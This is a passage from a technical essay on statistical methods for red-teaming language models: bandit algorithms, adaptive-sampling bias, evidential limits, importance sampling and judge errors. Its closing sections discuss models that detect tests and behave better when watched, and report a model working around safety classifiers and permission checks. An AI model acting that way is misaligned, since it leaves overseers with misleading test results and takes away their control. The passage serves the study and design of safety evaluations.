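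Truncation biases the search for the safest model towards dangerous ones, because it lowers the estimated mean harm most for models with the heaviest tails. Kagrecha and colleagues warn that it can make a heavy-tailed arm look best when the true best arm has a light tail. With $q = 0.3$ and 3,750 tests, the truncation threshold for the mean is about 12. When larger harms are left out, the mean is 0.0026 for A, 0.02 for C and 0.025 for B, so the rule would nearly always name A as the safest. The guarantee doesn't cover A and B because their means are infinite, but a team wouldn't know this from its data.

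### Choosing by CVaR or EVaR

Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, adapt successive rejects to find the lowest CVaR. For light tails, the exponent in their error bound is proportional to the budget times the tail fraction. If the team scores models by their worst 1% of cases, the bound treats 10,000 tests like 100. Heavy tails require a truncated estimate with a known limit on the moment of some order $p$ between 1 and 2. The chance of an error larger than $x$ in the estimated CVaR is then at most about

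$$8\exp\!\left(-c\,n\,(\tau x)^{p/(p-1)}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the tail fraction. The power $p/(p-1)$ is 2 when $p = 2$ and 11 when $p = 1.1$, so a small tail fraction combined with a heavy tail quickly becomes unaffordable.

*EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (Ahmadipour and Garivier, 2025) gives a fixed-confidence lower bound for EVaR and an algorithm that attains it as $\delta$ goes to 0. Both assume losses between 0 and 1, so they suit judges' scores. EVaR is never below CVaR at the same level, which makes it the more cautious measure. But the paper also shows that in any one-parameter exponential family, the arm with the lowest EVaR also has the lowest mean. Scores of 0 or 1 belong to such a family, so with them, choosing by EVaR or by the mean gives the same model.

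### Choosing by a quantile

Choosing by a quantile again needs no moment bound. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits* (Nikolakakis, Kalogerias and colleagues, 2020) measures the gap between two arms in probability instead of harm. The gap is roughly how much probability would have to move in each distribution to reverse the order of the two quantiles. If the gap is 0, no number of tests can reliably show which quantile is higher. Otherwise the number of tests needed grows like one over the square of the gap, up to logarithmic factors, however heavy the tails are.

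The rule is successive elimination, using confidence intervals whose endpoints are ordered observations. The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose for extreme quantiles. To compare the 99.5% quantiles of three models at 95% confidence, the rule needs about 645,000 tests of each model before it can drop any.

Howard and Ramdas (2021), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, do much better with *confidence sequences*. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, that all contain the true value together with a stated probability. For the harm level that an episode exceeds with probability $\tau$, the interval after $n$ tests runs from the level that a share $\tau+u_n$ of the tests exceeded to the level that a share $\tau-u_n$ exceeded, where

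$$u_n = 1.5\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)\,\ell_n}+0.8\,\ell_n,\qquad \ell_n=\frac{1.4\ln\ln(2.1n)+\ln(10/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $\tau = 5\%$, $\delta = 5\%$ and 1,000 tests, $u_n$ is 0.036, so the interval runs from about the 86th-largest harm to the 14th-largest. The factor $\tau(1-\tau)$, which Hoeffding's inequality lacks, keeps the interval short for extreme quantiles.

Their rule QLUCB applies the LUCB idea to these intervals. They simulated ten arms with Cauchy distributions, the important case for heavy-tailed harm, with nine arms identical and one shifted upwards, and varied the quantile from 5% to 95%. They also tried uniform and normal arms. In every case, QLUCB with the better of two interval types needed, on average, at most a fifth as many samples as two earlier algorithms. Most of the saving came from the tighter intervals.

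These simulations allowed the rule to return any arm within 2.5 percentage points of the target quantile. That tolerance would be useless at the 99.5% level, where the whole tail is 0.5%. With no tolerance, QLUCB's upper bounds on the 99.5% quantiles of Models A, B and C stay infinite until each model has been tested about 6,500 times. The rule therefore needs at least 19,500 tests, nearly twice the budget, before it can identify B as the most harmful.

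With a fixed budget of 10,000 tests, the team can make the same choice easily. If it splits the tests equally and picks the model with the highest observed 99.5% quantile, it picks B in more than 99.9% of runs. It couldn't prove that B is the right choice, because the proof would have to cover other models that could have produced the same data. *Quantile Bandits for Best Arms Identification* (Zhang and Ong, 2021) gives a general theorem for the fixed-budget case, but it assumes that the hazard rate never falls as harm increases. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Pareto severities, whose hazard rate, $\alpha/x$, falls as harm $x$ increases.

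The testers don't need exact harm values. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (Lau and Scarlett, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds an arm with nearly the highest quantile using only whether each score is at or below a chosen level. The number of tests grows almost as it would with exact scores. The team has to supply a range that contains the quantiles, but the number of tests depends on the size of that range only logarithmically. An evaluator who isn't allowed to disclose the details of a harm could still take part in such a search.

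### Averages after adaptive sampling

After choosing a model, the team will usually report each model's harm rate or average harm. These averages are biased if a policy decided how often to test each model.

Suppose a team looking for the most harmful model tests one with a true harm rate of 1%. The team runs 100 tests, and runs 900 more only if it has seen at least one harm. In 37% of cases it sees none, stops and reports a rate of 0. In the other cases, the additional tests correct most of any overestimate from the first 100. The reported rate averages 0.67%, so this policy underestimates the model's harm rate on average.

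A team looking for the safest model does the opposite and runs the 900 additional tests only if the first 100 show no harm. If the first 100 do show harm, testing stops, and no later results can correct an unlucky start. The reported rate averages 1.33%, above the true rate of 1%. UCB rules also tend to bias averages downwards when searching for the most harmful model and upwards when searching for the safest. The bias comes from dividing total harm by a number of tests that depends on the results. Expected total harm still equals the true average harm per test times the expected number of tests. In the first example, the expected totals are 6.7 harms and 670 tests, which gives 1%.

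Choosing the model with the lowest observed harm rate introduces a bias in the other direction. If three models each have a true harm rate of 1% and each gets 1,000 tests, the lowest observed rate will be about 0.7% on average. A developer that reports the observed rate of the model it chose as safest will therefore tend to understate that model's true rate, even if every model had the same number of tests.

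Confidence sequences deal with both problems. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a number of tests fixed in advance. If the team recomputes it after every test, the interval will almost certainly exclude the true value at some point. Howard and Ramdas's intervals hold at all sample sizes at once, so they remain valid whatever rule decides when a model's testing ends. The team can give each of three models' sequences a third of the error probability, which covers all three together and therefore whichever one it picks. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. For bounds that cover all quantiles at once, Howard and Ramdas report that they are about twice as wide over many orders of magnitude of sample size. The reported average is still biased, so the team should give the interval more prominence.

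Alternatively, the team can hold out a uniform sample by setting aside, say, 1,000 tests for each model before testing starts and not using their results to guide sampling or choose a model. The averages from these tests are unbiased, even for the chosen model, and ordinary confidence intervals for its harm rate are valid. However, this uses 3,000 of the 10,000 tests, and there is a 37% chance that the 1,000 tests of Model A show no harm. The held-out average for severity is also unreliable despite being unbiased, so it is better to report the harm rate and a severity quantile that 1,000 tests can estimate reliably.

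## Red-team practice and the assumptions of the bandit model

Anthropic's published testing appears to follow fixed plans rather than shifting effort between model versions as results come in. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that evaluations use the final snapshots unless otherwise specified. The choice of version can also depend on the purpose of the test. Anthropic used the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to measure whether the model could run an influence campaign, and found that the fully trained model still refused.

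Anthropic often gives each model the same number of tests when comparing them. For example, its internal test of safeguards against an automated attacker uses eight runs per model. Its evaluation of harmful requests may divide responses less evenly, since the margin of error is 0.73 percentage points for Fable 5.1 and 0.16 for Opus 5. If the margins reflect only the number of scored responses, Opus 5 had about 15 times as many as Fable 5.1, although a different way of calculating them could also produce the gap.

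Outside testers worked on a scale similar to the 10,000 episodes in the running example. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts. In its account of external testing, Anthropic doesn't say how much effort each iteration of the model received.

Published bandit and scheduling methods for red-teaming, such as *RedTWIZ* (2025), *Red-Bandit* (2025) and *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), mostly choose among strategies for testing one model and score each attempt 0 or 1.

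### The evidential ceiling

The total number of tests limits what a team can learn, however it divides them. Kaur calls this limit the *evidential ceiling* and defines it as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds of elevated versus acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget.

Suppose a model's harm rate is $p$ if its risk is elevated and $rp$ if its risk is acceptable, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. If $n$ independent tests show no harm, the odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of

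$$\left(\frac{1-rp}{1-p}\right)^n.$$

For the odds to fall by a factor of at least $F$, the team therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln F}{\ln\big((1-rp)/(1-p)\big)} \approx \frac{\ln F}{p(1-r)}.$$

Kaur gives the following numbers of harmless tests for $r = 0.5$, which means that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

| Fall in the odds | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
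| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Before releasing a model, a team should require the odds that it is unsafe to fall by a factor that depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, they must fall by a factor of 100.

At a 1% harm rate, existing benchmarks are large enough to be useful. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public safety benchmark, lowers the odds by a factor of about 14. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same result lowers them by only 3%.

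Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed harm. At a 1% rate, one harm in 520 tests is evidence for the safer hypothesis, because the team would expect about 5 harms if the risk were elevated and 2.6 if it were acceptable. One harm becomes evidence of elevated risk only when $p$ is below about 2.7 in 1,000. Below about 1.3 in 1,000, one harm is stronger evidence of elevated risk than a clean result is of acceptable risk.

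With at most 100,000 independent tests, a clean result can halve the odds only if $p$ is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends seeking other kinds of evidence rather than larger benchmarks. A stricter judge that counts borderline answers as harmful raises $p$, which can put a category of harm above that threshold.

Comparing two models takes more tests than putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. A team needs about 3,679 tests of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a harm rate of 0.5% and one of 1%.

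### Moving tests cannot raise the total

An equal split among three models gives each a third of the tests, so a bandit policy can at most triple the number of tests any one model receives. This at most triples the bits of evidence that a clean result provides about that model, whereas the rates of serious harms differ by factors of thousands.

If a team runs all 10,000 tests on one model, a clean result can halve the odds only for harms with a rate above about 1.4 in 10,000. Harms above 100 occur in about 1.6 of every 10,000 episodes of Model B, just above this threshold, but in only 0.4 of every 10,000 for Model A.

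Ten thousand tests are far too few to assess harms above 100,000. Both models produce such harms about 3 times in 10 million episodes, so 10,000 tests without one would lower the odds by less than 0.2%. Halving the odds would take about 4.4 million tests of each model. A better policy can avoid using tests on questions that the data have already settled, but it can't make up for a shortfall of 4.39 million tests.

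### Why the success rate is not enough

A team can get more evidence from the same budget if its tests discriminate better between high-risk and acceptable models. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial finds harm if the model's risk is elevated, and $q_0$ the chance if its risk is acceptable. Kaur measures the evidence from a trial that finds nothing as

$$\kappa = \log_2\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}$$

bits, where each bit halves the odds of elevated risk.

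In Kaur's illustrative examples, a procedure with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$ provides 3.17 bits per trial. It provides only 0.58 bits if $q_0$ is 0.85, and none if $q_0$ is 0.9, because it is then just as likely to fail on a high-risk model as on an acceptable one. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed, measures only $q_1$, so it can't distinguish these three procedures.

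Matching 3.17 bits would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%, or about 440 at a rate of 1%. One trial of an adaptive procedure is a whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous replies, has run only one trial. If a campaign uses 400 requests, the limit in Anthropic's internal test, it takes about as many requests as ordinary prompting when the harm rate is 1%, and about a tenth as many when the rate is 0.1%.

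To estimate $q_1$, the team needs a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, which could be a helpful-only version. Developers often build helpful-only models, but Kaur finds that almost none report how often their tests detect harm in them. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because the team needs a model it already knows to be acceptable.

### Sampling from an altered model

*Importance sampling* makes rare harmful answers easier to measure. The team samples answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then corrects for the alteration. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses the estimate

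$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ are the probabilities that the original and altered models give answer $x$, and $h(x)$ is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers with probability 1 in 10,000. In an ideal case, the altered copy gives the same harmful answers half the time, in the same proportions. Each harmful answer gets a weight of 0.0002, and 500 samples from the copy estimate the original model's probability with a standard error of about 4.5% of its true value. With 500 samples from the original model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

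The gain is smaller in practice because the altered copy gives a different mix of answers, which makes the weights uneven. The paper reports tests of the method on five open-weight models with 313 harmful requests. Across its benchmarks, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples per request.

The ranking of models can also depend on how many times each request is sampled. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples. After 10,000, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

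The method requires the model's weights, so an outside team with ordinary access can't use it. A policy that uses the weighted values as scores may need robust estimates of the mean, because an answer the altered copy rarely gives can have a very large weight.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

A team without access to the weights can extrapolate from repeated attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1. If $R_N$ is the share of requests that produce no harmful answer in $N$ attempts, then for large $n$ and $N$

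$$R_N \approx R_n\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^a,$$

where $a$ is the parameter of the Beta distribution that controls how many requests have a very small chance of success. For example, if 40% of requests resist 100 attempts and $a = 0.3$, about 20% should resist 1,000.

The number of attempts until the first success therefore has a power-law tail with index $a$. Feng and colleagues often find $a$ below 1, which implies an infinite mean number of attempts, even though every attempt scores 0 or 1.

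They tested the formula on 159 requests with three test methods, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a method that takes each request's observed success rate as its true rate. Under that method, a request that fails all 100 attempts has a predicted success rate of zero, however many more attempts are made.

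The error was larger when the number of attempts varied between requests, even when the average was the same. A policy that keeps moving attempts to promising requests could therefore make the extrapolation less accurate. In another application, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) had to add a share of requests that never succeed, which a Beta distribution doesn't allow.

### When to stop a long test

In tests with many turns, the team must also decide how long to continue each conversation. If it stops one after 20 harmless turns, it learns only that any harm would have come later.

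*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) studies a related problem, in which the evaluator samples answers to a prompt until one is unsafe. The simplest plan sets a random limit on the number of answers for each prompt, regardless of how risky it looks. Few runs are then long enough to check a prediction of late failure, and those few get very large weights, which can make the bounds unreliable. The paper's optimised plan sets the limit according to the prompt.

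*How Efficient Is Your Agent* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents an adaptive method that builds on Feldman and Romano's work on multi-turn tests. Before each task, the method predicts an upper bound on the number of steps until a chosen event. It then runs the task up to that bound with some probability, and otherwise skips it. If the bound is 100 steps and the budget averages 25 per task, the method can run one task in four and give each observed failure of the bound a weight of 4. It uses the results to adjust later bounds and probabilities.

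The experiments measured how long agents took to succeed at coding, information retrieval and instruction-following tasks. On the coding and retrieval tasks, the method's bounds were tighter than those of a calibrated alternative, and the share of tasks that finished within them was closer to the 90% target. Maor Lotan and colleagues suggest using the method for unsafe behaviour too, but didn't test this. The guarantee also assumes that the judge correctly identifies the event.

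### Testers learn and developers patch

The bandit model assumes that an arm behaves the same way in every episode, but in red-teaming, returns often rise as testers learn. *Adaptive Adversaries* ran automated attackers on 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded on the first turn 0–1% of the time, and 8.3–19.0% of the time when they had 15 rounds to adapt.

UCB can drop a model before the testers have learned how to test it. If breaking any one of three models took 15 rounds, a team with only 15 rounds in total would find nothing by giving five to each. *Rising bandits* account for this learning by letting an arm's expected score increase with the number of tests, but their guarantees usually require each test to improve the score by less than the last. A breakthrough after a long run of failures violates that condition.

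The team could instead count a whole campaign as one episode. With 400 requests per campaign, 10,000 requests allow only 25 campaigns, or about eight per model. Testers can still learn from one campaign to the next, and a technique they discover on B may also work on C. Some rising-bandit models allow tests of one arm to raise the expected reward of another, but the team must then specify which AI models are linked in this way.

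Patches also change the arms. A developer that knows when it patched a model can treat the new version as a new arm, though it then starts with little data. An outside team may not know about the patch. Algorithms for *non-stationary bandits* handle such changes by giving recent tests more weight, using only a window of recent tests, or restarting when the scores appear to change.

These remedies work poorly for rare harms. A window of 1,000 tests can easily show no harm from Model A even if nothing has changed. By Kaur's calculation, detecting that a patch has halved a 1% harm rate would take about 3,679 tests before the patch and as many after it, or 74% of the budget for one model.

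If developers patch whatever the testers find, testing itself reduces harm. *Rotting bandits* cover scores that decline as an arm receives more tests. Their usual guarantees, like those for rising and non-stationary bandits, assume bounded or light-tailed scores.

### Judges make mistakes

A judge's errors can make models harder to distinguish even when the errors affect every model equally. Suppose a judge catches every harm but flags 2% of harmless answers. The observed harm rates of Models B and C then rise from 1% and 2% to about 3% and 4%. The order stays the same, but the Lai–Robbins figure for B at $T = 10{,}000$ rises from about 2,950 tests to 6,700.

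Judge error rates that differ between models can reverse the ranking. If the judge flags 2% of B's harmless answers but only 0.5% of C's, the observed rates are 2.98% for B and 2.49% for C, and more tests would make the team more confident in the wrong ranking.

This can happen if models write in different styles. Anthropic grades its test of single harmful requests conservatively, so it counts some responses as failures even though they discourage the harmful use. A model that often answers this way will look worse than one that simply refuses.

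*Bandits with corrupted rewards* allow some scores to be wrong, but their regret grows with the total corruption. If a judge is wrong in a fixed share of episodes, total corruption grows in proportion to $T$, and the regret guarantee is of little use. The team has to estimate the judge's errors separately for each model, for example by having experts check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers.

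### Tests that resemble each other

Many prompts are variations on a few templates, so their results are correlated. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides the number of tests by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of tests in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation within groups. With 25 tests per group and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 10,000 tests carry about as much information as 2,940 independent ones.

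Repeated attempts on the same request can add little information about the average success rate. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues use Beta parameters of 0.4 and 4, which imply a correlation of about 0.19. With 159 requests and 100 attempts on each, the 15,900 attempts would be worth about 820 independent ones for estimating that average. Extra attempts on a request still help predict what happens in 1,000 attempts, but adding requests is a better way to estimate the average.

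Reporting only part of the data can hide this problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported problems on four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, but the card didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers could therefore estimate the share of prompts with a problem, but not the share of harmful responses.

UCB1 still works when scores are dependent, as long as earlier scores don't change an arm's expected next score. Working through one template at a time violates this condition, because one harmful answer makes another harmful answer more likely. Drawing each prompt at random from a collection, with replacement, satisfies the condition. The result applies only to that collection, so the team still needs many different templates to learn about harm more generally.

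### Models that detect tests

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of being tested influenced a choice the model made in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema argues that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

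Suppose Model C recognises 60% of tests as tests and never does harm in those. Its observed harm rate falls from 2% to 0.8%, below B's 1%, so B looks like the most harmful model.

No bandit variant can correct for a difference between behaviour in tests and behaviour in real use from test scores alone. If two possible versions of Model C behave identically in tests but differently in use, every test history has the same probability under both. The KL divergence between the two distributions over histories is therefore zero, however many tests the team runs. The team needs an assumption that links behaviour in tests to behaviour in use.

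Even without test detection, the prompts may not represent real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of text similarity, the average score was 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble deliberate misuse.

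Monitoring provides evidence from actual use. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Even if the model behaved the same way in tests, 10,000 tests could easily miss behaviour that rare. Monitoring can cover far more episodes, but any episode can do real damage, and users decide how many episodes each model gets.
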